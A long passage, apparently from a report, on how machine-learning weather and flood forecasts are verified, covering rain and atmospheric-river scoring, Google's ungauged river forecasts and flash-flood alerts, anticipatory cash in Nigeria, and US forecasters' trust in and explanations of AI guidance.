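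Their method imitates a forecaster who sees heavy rain near a town on the map and concludes that the town might get it. It treats all the forecast values in a rectangle around the station as an ensemble. In the row of ten cells, a station in cell 4 with a five-cell neighbourhood would get the values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 40 from the displaced forecast, or a 20% chance of 40 mm. The ordinary CRPS, without the correction for ensemble size, then changes as follows when averaged over the row:

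| Forecast | Single cells | Five-cell neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced storm | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Blurred rain | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| No rain | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Lower is better, so the displaced storm goes from last place to first.

The real forecasts gave similar results. Loveday and Hertneky used the threshold-weighted CRPS to focus on rain above the 99th percentile. GraphCast was better than HRRR at every lead time when compared point by point. When the rectangles covered about the same area for both models, HRRR was better only at short lead times. For rain above the 99.9th percentile, HRRR was significantly better only at a lead time of six hours, with the larger of the two rectangles.

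HRRR's improvement may come partly from having more values in each rectangle. The smaller rectangle, 21 by 27 km, contains 63 HRRR values but only one from GraphCast, and CRPS rewards a forecast that expresses uncertainty. The pattern was similar in the larger rectangle, which contains 567 HRRR values and nine from GraphCast. The comparison is a fair test of what a forecaster can read from each map, but a weaker test of each model's ability to predict rain.

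To get closer to the second question, the researchers corrected each model's typical errors and scored the forecasts again. HRRR was still better six hours ahead. Beyond 24 hours, the difference was not significant in the larger rectangles. GraphCast's raw forecasts had far too little heavy rain. Its coarse grid was only part of the reason, because averaging HRRR's forecasts over blocks of similar size weakened their heavy rain much less.

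Loveday and Hertneky suggest that HRRR's early lead may come from the radar data in its analysis. HRRRCast starts from the same analysis, so it might share the advantage, whereas a global model with a finer grid but no radar data might not.

### Finding atmospheric rivers

Atmospheric rivers are large enough for global models to represent, but scores based on single grid points can mislead here too. Meteorologists identify these rivers from moisture transport, the amount of water vapour that the wind carries past a point, added up through the depth of the atmosphere. A detection program looks for a long, narrow band where the transport is high. Suppose the program marks points above 350 units, and these are the values along a line across a river:

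| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 200 | 260 | 380 | 380 | 260 | 200 | – |
| Sharp forecast, one point off | 200 | 200 | 260 | 380 | 380 | 260 | 77 |
| Smooth forecast | 220 | 280 | 340 | 340 | 280 | 220 | 28 |

The smooth forecast's error is slightly more than a third of the sharp forecast's, but the program detects no river in it. In the sharp forecast, the program detects a river of the right width, with half of it in the right place.

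Real forecasts show a milder version of this. *GraphCast* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, reports that GraphCast's errors in moisture transport were 10–25% lower than those of HRES over the eastern Pacific and the North American coast. But Messori and colleagues describe a study in which HRES detected atmospheric rivers on the US West Coast better than five learned models did during the first four days. One of the five, Aurora, was the worst at detecting rivers despite having low errors on individual variables. *Atmospheric Rivers in Machine Learning Weather Models* (Swenson, Moore and Mahoney, 2026) reports that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather made winter rivers over the North Pacific slightly too weak and too small.

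How the models compare at forecasting atmospheric rivers depends heavily on the program used to detect the rivers. Lopez-Marti, Olivetti and colleagues (2025), in *Can data-driven weather models accurately forecast atmospheric rivers?*, applied three detection programs to forecasts for 2020. GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had about the same error in moisture transport as HRES, or slightly less, but underestimated the highest values more. HRES did relatively better when the program had the strictest rules about shape, especially in the mid-latitudes and at short lead times. Overall, no model was consistently or significantly better. Messori and colleagues, two of whom worked on the study, later summarised it as showing a clear advantage for HRES with geometric programs, which is stronger than the study's own conclusions.

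McGovern and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their benchmark. In almost all cases, the learned models' forecast areas of high moisture transport overlapped the actual areas more than HRES's did. The learned models also predicted more accurately where atmospheric rivers would make landfall in North America, though not in Europe or Australia. In one case study, AIFS did best among the learned models but missed an area of intense moisture transport over British Columbia that HRES predicted.

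Messori and colleagues object to the whole approach because many detection programs were designed for physics-based models and reanalyses, and may put learned models at a disadvantage. In the example above, the program would find the river exactly if the threshold for the smooth forecast were 330 instead of 350. The fixed threshold discarded information that the forecast contained. Setting thresholds from each model's own past forecasts would remove this disadvantage.

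The objection probably doesn't account for all of HRES's advantage. Lopez-Marti and colleagues think the strictest program in their test is less sensitive to smoothing because it uses a relative threshold, yet it was the one with which HRES did relatively better. The program's rules about shape could still favour physics-based output. A service that feeds forecasts into an existing detection program will get that program's misses, whatever their cause, until someone adjusts the program.

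*Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (Vicens-Miquel, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) compared daily rain forecasts from GraphCast, AIFS and two of NOAA's physics-based systems with satellite estimates. It reports that the learned models were much better at placing heavy rain, but the size of their lead is hard to believe. One day ahead, the correlation between forecast and observed rain was above 0.70 for the learned models but below about 0.13 for the GFS, one of the NOAA systems. That would make the GFS less accurate one day ahead than GraphCast is ten days ahead. Yet in the paper's own example from North America, all four systems reproduced the broad direction of the rain band at short lead times. A mismatch in the data seems a more likely explanation than such a poor forecast.

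The learned models GraphCast and AIFS forecast moderate to heavy rain too often one day ahead. Where the heaviest rain fell, they forecast too much at short lead times and too little by the tenth day. Some of the later shortfall occurs because the models put storms in the wrong place. Errors in both amount and location matter for flood forecasts because a river's flow depends on the total rain that falls within its catchment.

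## Google's flood forecasts for rivers without gauges

A forecast that misplaces a storm by a few kilometres can still be right about a river with a large catchment, the area of land that drains into it. A shortage of measurements is a harder problem, because hydrologists normally adjust a river model to years of flow records from that river. *AI Increases Global Access to Reliable Flood Forecasts* (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) reports that only a few percent of the world's catchments have a gauge, and that richer countries tend to have more public records. Almost 90% of the 1.8 billion people vulnerable to floods live in low- and middle-income countries.

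Google's flood warnings began in South Asia in 2018. Three years later the system still covered only large rivers with gauges, according to *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (2021). Google now forecasts river floods up to seven days ahead in about 150 countries with more than two billion people, as Matias and Brandt (2026) report in *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*. To expand that far, Google had to forecast floods on rivers without gauges.

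### From rain to river flow

Google's model treats the land upstream of each forecast point as one unit. It uses daily rain, snowfall, temperature, air pressure and radiation, all averaged over that land, along with a fixed description of the terrain, soils, climate and land use. It processes the past 365 days in order, then seven days of weather forecasts. The forecasts come from ECMWF's physics-based model and, in the current version, also from a machine-learning model by Google DeepMind.

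The model is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a set of numbers, called its state, from one day to the next. Each day, one part of the network scales down the old state, another adds information from the new weather, and a third turns the result into an output. The state can therefore act as a memory of snow and soil moisture. Soil moisture matters because 30 mm of rain produces much more flow on saturated ground than on dry ground.

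The model outputs river flow as a daily depth of water over the catchment. One millimetre a day over a 1,000 km² catchment is a million cubic metres a day, or 11.6 m³/s. Using depth lets Google train a single model on catchments from 2 km² to over 4 million km².

The model gives a probability distribution for each day's flow, with a long tail towards high flows. Flood Hub, Google's public map, plots only the median, according to Google Research's *Our Models*. If the model gives a 30% chance that a river will pass its danger level, the median stays below that level and the plotted line shows no flood, although a user with a cost–loss threshold of 10% ought to act.

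### Return periods as alert thresholds

A flow of 500 m³/s may be a disaster on one river and normal on another, so forecasters often define danger by return period. A five-year flood is a flow with a one-in-five chance of being reached or exceeded in any year. The chance of at least one such flood over five years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. To find the threshold, analysts take the highest flow of each year, fit a curve to these peaks and read off the flow that has a 20% chance of being exceeded in any year.

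On a river without a gauge, forecasters can set the alert threshold from the model's simulation of past years. Suppose the true five-year flood is 1,000 m³/s but the model's flows are always 40% too low. The model's five-year threshold is then 600 m³/s, and a forecast of 650 m³/s correctly sets off an alert, even though the flow itself is badly wrong. The method cancels any constant proportional error. But the threshold is specific to one version of the model. If an upgrade lowers all the flows by 10% and nobody recalculates the threshold, some floods will no longer set off an alert.

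A return period measures how unusual a flow is, which is only loosely related to the damage it causes. A five-year flood may stay between embankments in one town and enter hundreds of houses in another. Someone has to use a flood map or local knowledge to estimate the damage in each place.

### The test on withheld rivers

*Global prediction of extreme floods in ungauged watersheds*, which Nearing and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, provides the main evidence for forecasting without gauges. They divided 5,680 gauges at random into ten groups, trained the model on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. They also excluded the test years, and a year on either side, from the training data. The model therefore had no flow data from the river or the period on which they tested it.

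They compared it with the Global Flood Awareness System (GloFAS), which ECMWF runs for the European Union's Copernicus emergency service. Three of the paper's authors were at ECMWF. A forecast counted as a hit if the predicted and measured flows passed their respective thresholds within two days of each other. The score, F1, combines misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms).

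Finley's tornado forecasts would score 0.37. This is how the two river models compared on estimates of the current day's flow:

| Return period | Gauges where Google's model scored higher | Equal | Gauges where GloFAS scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 64% | 1% | 35% |
| 2 years | 70% | 3% | 27% |
| 5 years | 60% | 13% | 27% |
| 10 years | 49% | 27% | 24% |

The ties probably increase because there are so few large floods to score. The dataset averages about 27 years per catchment, which would include fewer than three ten-year floods on average.

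Google's model was better than GloFAS on average, but its scores were still modest. For five-year floods, its average F1 ranged from 0.21 in South America to 0.46 in the south-west Pacific, while GloFAS's ranged from 0.15 in South America to 0.32 in Europe. If misses and false alarms are equally common, an F1 of 0.21 means the model catches about one flood in five and about one alert in five is correct.

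In the best-known result, Google's model scored better five days ahead than GloFAS did for the current day on one-year floods, and about the same on two-year and five-year floods. The researchers could not compare the two at equal lead times because the archive of past GloFAS forecasts did not yet cover a full year. On a large river, the practical gain in lead time could be well under five days, because much of the water due in five days is already in the channel upstream and GloFAS's own five-day forecast may be nearly as good as its estimate for today.

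The comparison was uneven in other ways too. It included gauges and years that GloFAS's developers had used to adjust it, which favoured GloFAS, but Google's model had the advantage of two sources of rain data that GloFAS did not use. The paper's strongest result is that Google's model did about as well as GloFAS at the 1,144 gauges where GloFAS had been adjusted to local records, without using those records and on the measure to which GloFAS was tuned.

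Dividing the gauges at random makes the test easier than many real cases, because a withheld gauge may have neighbours in the training data, sometimes on the same river. Nearing and colleagues therefore also withheld whole continents, climate zones and river systems. When they withheld climate zones, GloFAS matched Google's model on some general measures of daily flow. The flood scores in the table come from the random division, so they are a reasonable guide for an unmeasured river in a well-measured region. The stricter tests are more relevant for a country whose neighbours also lack gauges.

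### The current model and outside checks

Google has since increased the training data to nearly 16,000 gauges and changed the network to cope better when a source of weather data is missing. Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, tested the new version on 1,223 catchments. They measured how many days ahead its forecasts still matched the skill of the old version's forecasts for the current day. More data and better weather forecasts added six days on rivers with gauges but only one day on rivers without them, where improvement was most needed.

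Their measure was the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − forecast)² / Σ(observed − average)².

The score is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that always predicts the river's average flow. It covers every day in the record, so a higher score does not show how many more floods the model would predict. Daily flows also do not show the peak on a small river that rises and falls within hours.

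The weather data used in training could be a further weakness. The training period begins in 1980, but ECMWF's archived forecasts start too late to cover most of it. For the earlier years, Google replaces the forecasts with reanalysis, which reconstructs the rain that fell. A model trained this way could learn to rely too much on forecast rain.

There is less evidence from outside Google. Nearing and Cohen write in *The next chapter in flood resilience* that the Czech Hydrometeorological Institute tested the model and found its forecasts comparable with those of traditional models adjusted to local rivers. That is a good result in a country with plenty of gauges, though the account is Google's own. ECMWF has also built a machine-learning river model, and its paper, *AIFL* (2026), describes Google's as a "strong data-driven benchmark" for ungauged rivers. But the two models can be compared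 against measured flow only on rivers that have gauges. The investigative group Bellingcat, which wrote a guide to the map for researchers, *Google Flood Hub*, says it could not check Google's claim about reliability.

### Checking a forecast that nobody can measure

When forecasts can't be checked locally, a catchment's characteristics can help predict how well the model will do there. Nearing and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether the flood score at each withheld gauge would be above or below average, and it was right 73% of the time. Google's model tends to do better in small and humid catchments. However, the researchers could not predict where GloFAS would be the better choice. Where it was, their method still chose Google's model 68% of the time. A weather service can therefore get a rough idea of whether to trust the forecast, but it gets little help in choosing between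 the two systems when they disagree.

Agreement between the two systems is only weak evidence that a forecast is right, because both rely heavily on ECMWF's weather data and can make the same mistake, as successive runs of one model can.

Satellites provide a more direct check. Google trains a separate inundation model, which predicts the area under water, on flood maps from the Sentinel-1 radar satellites. The satellites pass over a given place only every several days. If they pass every six days, they will catch about one in three two-day floods and every flood that lasts a week. The record therefore over-represents long floods on large rivers. Google calibrates the radar maps with ordinary satellite images from the same dates. Cloud can obscure these images, so floods under persistent cloud are probably under-represented. The flood maps also show the extent of the water but don't directly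 measure the flow that the river model predicts.

People on the riverbank can see the short floods that satellites miss. Their reports are most useful if the observers record the water level every day. If they go to the river only after an alert, they will document hits and false alarms but no misses, so the model will seem to detect every flood.

Google does mark some of this uncertainty. By default, Flood Hub shows only forecast points that meet Google's standards for evaluation, but users can switch on the less certain ones. Google's *REST Resource* describes a field called "qualityVerified" and advises caution when it is false. Programs can read this flag, so Google's labeling goes further than what ECMWF and NOAA did for cyclone winds in 2025. However, the flag doesn't indicate in which direction a forecast is likely to be wrong.

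### Flash floods and the news

Flash flood forecasts are even harder to verify, because flash floods often happen far from any river gauge. In March 2026, Google added forecasts of urban flash floods to Flood Hub. The model estimates the probability of a flash flood in the next 24 hours for each 20 by 20 km square with more than about 100 people per square kilometre.

*Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes how Google used its language model Gemini to build the training record from news reports in 80 languages. Gemini separated actual floods from warnings and worked out where and when each flood happened, which produced 2.6 million flood records since 2000. In a manual check, 60% of the records had both the right place and the right time, and 82% were close enough to be useful, for example in the right district or within a day of the peak. The records included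 85–100% of the severe floods listed in an international disaster database since 2020.

The press covers severe floods well but misses more of the smaller ones, especially where there are few reporters. In *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*, Zlydenko and Cohen (2026) acknowledge that an alert for an unreported flood counts as a false alarm, as with Finley's tornadoes. They checked 100 alerts on each continent by hand and found that many of those counted as false alarms were for real floods.

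The same gap can affect the forecast itself. Suppose the true chance of a flash flood on a given day is 40% in each of two cities, but the press reports every flood in one city and only half of them in the other. A model trained on these reports would learn probabilities of 40% and 20% if inputs such as population density and land use let it tell the cities apart. A user who acts when the forecast reaches 30% would protect the first city but not the second. Testing the model on more news reports would not expose the error, because the 20% forecast would match the frequency of reported floods.

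Zlydenko and Cohen also scored the US National Weather Service's flash-flood warnings by their method. The warnings detected 22% of the floods, and 44% of the warnings were followed by a reported flood. Google's model achieved similar results in many countries in South America and South-East Asia, which suggests it has useful skill where no local system exists. Similar results do not make the two services equal, because US forecasters warn for smaller areas at shorter notice, and scoring over 20 km squares and 24 hours does not measure that precision. For many African countries, the disaster database lists fewer than ten events, so Zlydenko and Cohen could not estimate how many floods the model misses there.

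### Who issues the warning

Google Research states on *Flood Hub* that the flood conditions shown are approximate and "for informational purposes only", and advises users to check official sources. Yet Google also sends alerts to the public, including 115 million notifications to 23 million people in 2021, according to a company statement in the NZ Herald. Matias and Brandt say that Google now works with official alert agencies in more than 100 countries. When Flood Hub reached New Zealand, the company planned to offer its alert data to central and local government before sending alerts to individuals.

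That order makes sense, because a national agency may have information that Google's model lacks. The model generally uses no real-time data from governments, so it can forecast a rising river while the agency's gauge shows the water falling. For the next few hours, the gauge should usually count for more. Google's forecast is likely to add most several days ahead, or where the agency has no gauge. Similarly, the European Flood Awareness System, the regional counterpart of GloFAS, issues formal notifications for floods two to seven days ahead but none for the next 48 hours, according to ECMWF's documentation.

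Dividing the work between Google and a national agency leaves it unclear who is responsible for a missed flood. If Flood Hub shows no danger and the agency relies on it, Google can point to its notice, while the agency has no gauge record from that river to support its decision. An agency could reduce this problem by stating in advance which rivers it will issue warnings for on Google's forecast alone, and what other evidence it needs for the rest.

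Agencies can also run the model themselves. Google released the code on 3 June 2026, so a national service can train the model on local records without giving those records to the company. The Czech institute wrote software that connects the model to Delft-FEWS, a system that many flood forecasters already use. A service that retrains the model becomes responsible for testing it, since Google's published scores no longer apply to its version.

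### Forecasts and cash in Nigeria

Aid organisations use flood forecasts to release money before the water arrives. In 2024, the charity GiveDirectly used Flood Hub, other forecasts and residents' observations of the river to time payments in Nigeria's Kogi State. According to the charity's figures, reported in Ya Libnan's *When AI gives families time to escape a flood* (2026), GiveDirectly paid 3,250 people between 29 August and 6 October, starting with a transfer of $105, and the floods peaked on 21 October. Families moved children and older relatives to safer ground, bought essentials, and built rafts or raised platforms for their food and belongings.

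The last payment went out 15 days before the peak, more than twice as far ahead as Flood Hub can forecast. The system therefore can't have predicted the peak in time for the payments. It may have shown an earlier rise in the river, which residents could recognise as the start of a dangerous season.

In 2025, the United Nations and the Nigerian government set up a more formal arrangement for the Benue River in Adamawa State. The arrangement used thresholds based on both GloFAS and Flood Hub, according to Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria’s National After-Activation Review* (2025). On 8 September, the forecasts passed the threshold, which triggered the release of $7 million. Within 72 hours, the World Food Programme (WFP) had delivered cash to more than 83,500 people. Assistance of all kinds reached about 350,000 people, and warning messages reached more than 400,000.

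It is unclear how much Google's forecast contributed to the decision. WFP attributes the decision to a GloFAS forecast that flow at Wuroboki would reach at least 3,132 m³/s within five days. WFP also says the framework specified a trigger 14 to 20 days before the flood, which is beyond Flood Hub's range. The scheme covered only four local government areas, while floods affected 112 across the region.

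These figures show that money and messages can arrive quickly, but not how much loss the payments prevented, because there is no comparison with similar families who received nothing. In November 2025, after the money had gone out, Nigerian officials and aid workers reviewed the Adamawa operation and asked for better thresholds and clearer roles in producing and distributing warnings.

Pelumi and Ogunwumi (2026) argue in *From early warnings to anticipatory action* that many Nigerian families know a flood is coming but can't act in time. Android Central's *Google expands its AI-powered flood tracking service to 60 more countries* points out that Google's phone alerts miss some people because they require an internet connection and location services. Google's charitable arm therefore works with Red Cross organisations and Yale researchers on networks of trained volunteers who pass warnings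 on offline, according to HSToday.

Cash has an advantage over an evacuation order when the forecast is unreliable. If no flood comes, an evacuated family has lost days of work and may hesitate to leave next time, while a poor family that received $105 still has the money or what it bought. An aid organisation can therefore reasonably act on a lower probability of flooding than an official deciding whether to evacuate people.

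## Explaining storm guidance to US forecasters

A forecaster deciding whether a thunderstorm will bring large hail has much less time than a charity deciding whether to send cash ahead of a flood, and more to lose if the forecast is wrong. The Storm Prediction Center, the National Weather Service (NWS) office that issues national outlooks for severe storms, already uses several machine-learning models for part of its evidence on tornadoes, wind, hail and wildfires. Harrison, Jirak and Marsh (2026), in *Lessons Learned from the Development and Implementation of AI Forecast Guidance*, report that several challenges may have slowed forecasters' adoption of these models.

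A common explanation for forecasters' distrust of a model is that they can't see how it reaches its answer. AI2ES, a research institute funded by the US National Science Foundation to study trustworthy AI for weather, has interviewed forecasters to examine this.

### Sixteen forecasters and two prototypes

Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 NWS forecasters, each from a different office, between October 2021 and May 2022. Their median experience was 16 years. Each spent about an hour and a half on one of two prototypes that were new to them:

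- Nine saw storm-mode guidance. A neural network examines the storms in a physics-based forecast and gives the probability that each is a supercell (a rotating storm that often brings large hail), part of a line, or disorganised. People had labelled its training images by hand.
- Seven saw hail guidance. A random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, gives the probability of hail at least 2.54 cm across.

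The forecasters saw one introductory slide and rated the guidance from 0 ("can't be trusted at all") to 10 ("completely trustworthy"). They then read six further pieces of information, thinking aloud, and sorted each by its effect on their assessment:

| Information | Lowered it | No effect | Raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| Modelling technique | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Training | 1 | 2 | 11 |
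| Developers | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Interactive display (storm mode) | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Input variables (hail) | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Comparison with the official outlook (hail) | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Use with a different physics-based model (storm mode) | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher. One forecaster who gave a final rating of 8 still wanted personal experience with the guidance before trusting it further.

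These ratings show what reassures forecasters, which may not be what should reassure them. None of the forecasters saw the guidance fail badly, and some raised their assessment simply because the information was available. An interview that presented poor verification scores would have shown how closely they weighed the content.

The last row of the table is the most worrying. The developers trained the storm-mode network on one physics-based model and then ran it on another, the HRRR. Only two of the nine forecasters marked it down for this. Four marked it up, partly because the storms appeared where they expected them from their experience with the HRRR. The two cautious forecasters had a good reason, because a change of input caused ECMWF's false rain.

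### What forecasters ask for

Before the interviews, the forecasters rated 20 features of guidance as essential, useful or unnecessary. At least half rated seven of the features essential both when learning a new product and when using it on shift. They wanted to know how the guidance verifies, how it compares with other guidance, when it tends to fail and what its inputs are. They also wanted to compare it with observations, explore the output, and click on a point to see the inputs behind it.

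Forecasters' other needs depended on whether they were learning about the model or using it on shift. While learning, they wanted to know about the training data, how the model derives its output, why it works or fails, and what it would have predicted in past cases. On shift, they wanted to compare the forecast with similar guidance and see how it changed from run to run. One forecaster wanted preseason training to explain how the probabilities are derived, but did not expect to consult that explanation on the day of a storm.

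The same forecaster said that experienced forecasters build a mental "catalog or library" of which model does better in which weather pattern. Scores for a forecaster's own region, sorted by storm type and linked to days they remember, would add much more to this library than a single national score. The developers of Extreme Weather Bench had a similar aim. McGovern explains in *Building Trust in AI models for Extreme Weather* that they chose measures partly because forecasters already use them.

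*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combined these interviews with 13 more, which ran until July 2023, about guidance for coastal fog. The interviewers called the guidance AI from the start with 17 of the 29 forecasters. The other 12 heard the term only at the end, and none of them said it lowered their opinion of the guidance. One said they would probably assume that a product that used machine learning was better than one that didn't, but admitted that this was not the right way to think.

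Several forecasters also believed that such models continually learn from their own errors, but most models do not change until their developers retrain them. Forecasters who believe this might assume that a fault they saw last spring has since been corrected. Basic instruction could clear up the misunderstanding with little effort, and would probably improve forecasters' judgement more than a detailed account of neural networks.

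The interviews may make forecasters seem more open to learned models than they are. Wirz and colleagues acknowledge that sceptics may have declined to take part or kept quiet in front of researchers. The forecasters were also judging prototypes they had never used on shift, whereas duty forecasters in Norway have examined models of their own. But *An Assessment of How Domain Experts Evaluate Machine Learning in Operational Meteorology* supports the interview findings. It surveyed 133 forecasters, researchers and students at a 2021 NOAA testbed and reports few differences between how they evaluated machine-learning products and other guidance. Opacity may matter to forecasters, but they don't seem to hold learned models to a separate standard.

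### Trials on live weather

NOAA's testbed in Oklahoma brings forecasters and researchers together each spring to try new guidance on the day's weather. *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*, by Flora, Gallo and colleagues, describes a controlled trial that the team ran at the testbed in May and early June 2022, with participants joining online. Two groups drew hourly probability maps for tornadoes, hail and damaging wind. Both had a physics-based ensemble that updates rapidly as storms develop. One group also had a machine-learning model that turns the ensemble's output into the probability that each storm will produce each hazard. The researchers assigned participants to the groups at random and changed the groups during the week.

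NWS forecasters made better maps with the learned guidance. They scored 20–25% higher for hail and wind on a measure that weighs detections against false alarms over all probability thresholds. The gain for tornadoes exceeded 50%, but it is based on few tornadoes. On 3 May, the learned guidance highlighted north-west Ohio, where the raw ensemble had only a weak wind signal, and damaging winds followed.

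The learned model may not account for the whole gain in the trial. The group that had it also looked at more of the other products, and only an honour system stopped the control group from opening it. Flora and colleagues also suspect that the model is good at predicting winds that are just below the severe threshold but still bring down trees and get reported as severe. If so, a map could match the reports used for verification better without predicting truly severe wind any better.

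Despite their better maps, forecasters with the guidance were not significantly more confident. Confidence is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether guidance helps.

McGovern's *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* reports that participants in the 2024 testbed compared seven-day forecasts from three learned global models with those of the physics-based GFS. They rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days, more often than objective scores did, probably because its maps had more realistic detail.

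In 2025, the organisers hid the models' names from participants. Harrison, Supinie and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing the Skill and Sensitivity of AI-Generated Global NWP Emulators* that participants rated all the learned models that started from GFS data above the GFS, except Aurora. Aurora's maps were very smooth and often had weak winds. If participants had known the names the year before, hiding them may have helped the learned models, but the participants, the weather and the set of models had also changed.

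### Explaining one forecast or the whole model

An explanation can describe how a model generally behaves, such as which inputs most affect its hail forecasts over a season, or why it made a single forecast, such as a 50% chance of hail from a particular storm. A forecaster can study the model's general behavior before the season, but needs the explanation for a particular storm while that storm is approaching.

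The 2022 trial combined general and storm-specific information. Clicking on a storm opened a graphic that plotted its values for five inputs against those of past storms that had produced the same hazard. The developers had chosen the five inputs for their general importance, so they were the same for every storm. Asked which design they preferred, participants most often chose inputs specific to each storm. One participant would have used the general set where strong winds are common and the storm-specific set where they are rare.

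**Permutation importance** describes general behaviour. For a hail model that uses updraft strength, the speed of the rising air in a storm, the procedure is:

1. Score the model on a set of past storms.
2. Shuffle the updraft values among the storms and leave every other input in place. The values are still realistic but now belong to the wrong storms.
3. Score the model again. The loss of accuracy is the importance of updraft strength.
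4. Average the result over several shuffles, then repeat the procedure for each of the other inputs.

Measuring an input's importance by shuffling its values can understate the importance of inputs that carry the same information. Suppose a model predicts hail size perfectly by averaging two inputs that are always equal, each with variance σ². Shuffling one of them produces a mean squared error of σ²/2, while shuffling the two together produces 2σ². Tested separately, each input seems only a quarter as important as the pair. Many inputs in storm data overlap in this way, so a low ranking doesn't prove that the model doesn't use an input.

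**Shapley values** divide a single forecast among its inputs. They come from game theory, where they share out a joint payoff among the players. Suppose a hail model has two inputs, updraft strength and wind shear (the change of wind with height), and produces these probabilities for one storm:

| Inputs supplied | Probability of hail |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Updraft only | 30% |
| Shear only | 16% |
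| Both | 50% |

The inputs together raise the forecast by 40 percentage points, but the credit each one gets depends on which comes first. If updraft comes first, it adds 20 points and shear adds another 20. If shear comes first, it adds 6 and updraft adds 34. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

updraft = (20 + 34) / 2 = 27 points

shear = (20 + 6) / 2 = 13 points.

The two values add up to the 40 points, which is one reason the method is popular.

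A model usually can't run with an input missing, so the program has to fill the gap with values from other storms. In the table, it might have drawn the missing shear from all past storms, but it could instead draw only from storms with a similar updraft, which tend to have strong shear as well. The probabilities for updraft alone and shear alone might then be 42% and 20%, and the Shapley values would be 31 and 9. A choice that the forecaster never sees has changed the explanation, even though the model and its forecast are the same.

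**Saliency maps** suit neural networks that take whole maps as input, like the one for storm mode. For each grid point, a program calculates how much the forecast would change if the input there changed very slightly. It then shades the map so that the points with the largest effect are darkest.

### Testing explanations against a known answer

An explanation can look sensible to a meteorologist and still misdescribe the model. Testing the explanation method on a model whose workings are already known can reveal such errors. Suppose a model's hail probability rises by two percentage points for every metre per second of updraft, reaches 80% at 40 m/s, and stays there for stronger updrafts. In a storm with an updraft of 45 m/s, the forecast depends entirely on the updraft. Shapley values correctly attribute the forecast entirely to the updraft, but a saliency map shows the updraft as having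 no influence, because a slightly stronger or weaker one would leave the forecast at 80%. The saliency map correctly shows the effect of a small change, but it will mislead a forecaster who reads it as showing what produced the forecast.

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) ran this kind of test on a realistic scale in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*. They invented an outcome that was the sum of known contributions from each point on a map of sea-surface temperature, trained a network to predict it very accurately, and compared the results of several explanation methods with the known contributions. Some methods came close, but plain saliency did poorly because it measures sensitivity, not contribution.

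Adebayo and colleagues (2018) ran a cruder check on image-recognition networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replacing what the networks had learned with random numbers. Some methods for mapping which parts of an image influenced a network's output still produced almost the same maps, so those maps can't show much about what the model has learned.

An accurate explanation is useful only if it helps people predict what the model will do. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested this on a forecasting model outside meteorology. The researchers altered the three most influential inputs, and a judge predicted whether the output would rise, fall or stay about the same. With Shapley-based values alone, the judge was right 53% of the time. Adding a written explanation raised this to 58%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Always answering "higher" would have scored 47%,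 so the explanations gave at best modest help. The judge in this kind of research is often a language model, so the result may not hold for forecasters.

### A verified record or an explanation

Forecasters disagree about how much they need to understand about how a model works. One told Cains and colleagues, "I don't trust black boxes", and a fog forecaster told Wirz and colleagues that verification is useful but forecasters also need "a bit of a peek under the hood". Some hurricane forecasters feel a similar unease about Google's model. This view is sound, because a verification score averages over many past storms and the forecaster has to decide about one. If an explanation shows that a hail forecast rests mainly on a strong updraft, and radar shows that the storm is weak, the forecaster has a specific reason to discount the forecast.

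Other forecasters are content with results. In their view, a forecaster who sees a model performing well will "latch on to it right away" and, working in operations, doesn't need to know how it derives its output. This view also has much in its favour. Forecasters on shift don't have time to study how every product works, and a record of hits and false alarms is harder to misread than a saliency map. Cains and colleagues found that understanding can matter less once forecasters trust a model. Many participants in the 2022 trial barely used the explanation graphics, and some found that the graphics added to information overload.

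Neither scores nor explanations are enough when the weather falls outside the training data. A forecaster who relied on the good scores of the FourCastNet version trained without strong cyclones would have believed its forecast that Hurricane Lee would weaken. An explanation of the forecast probably wouldn't have helped, because it might well have pointed to the pressure and winds around the storm, which a meteorologist would expect a model to use. The description of the training data would have been a useful warning, because it showed that strong cyclones had been left out.

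ECMWF's false rain forecasts are a better argument for explaining individual forecasts. For a shower predicted over dry country, Shapley values would probably have attributed a suspiciously large share of the prediction to soil moisture. A forecaster could have reported that the same day, even though the model's track record showed no sign of the problem.

The graphic in the 2022 trial compares each storm with past ones, which suggests a way to combine the two kinds of evidence. It could alert a forecaster when an updraft is stronger than any in the training data. But it checks values one at a time, and any such check would have missed the Dubai flood. A better alert would be based on how far the whole set of inputs is from anything in the training data.

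Such an alert should also account for storms outside the local area. One forecaster told Wirz and colleagues that they would trust a physics-based model over a learned one trained on a single extreme example in a county. That is reasonable, but a learned model can also draw on storms from other regions, as the Dubai forecasts showed.

For everyday use, a model's verified record deserves more weight than an explanation of its forecast. A forecaster facing unfamiliar weather needs to know what the training data covered and how the model has failed before. Explanations of single forecasts are most useful for finding faults in the model, so developers may get more out of them than forecasters on a busy shift.

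### Over-reliance and lost skill

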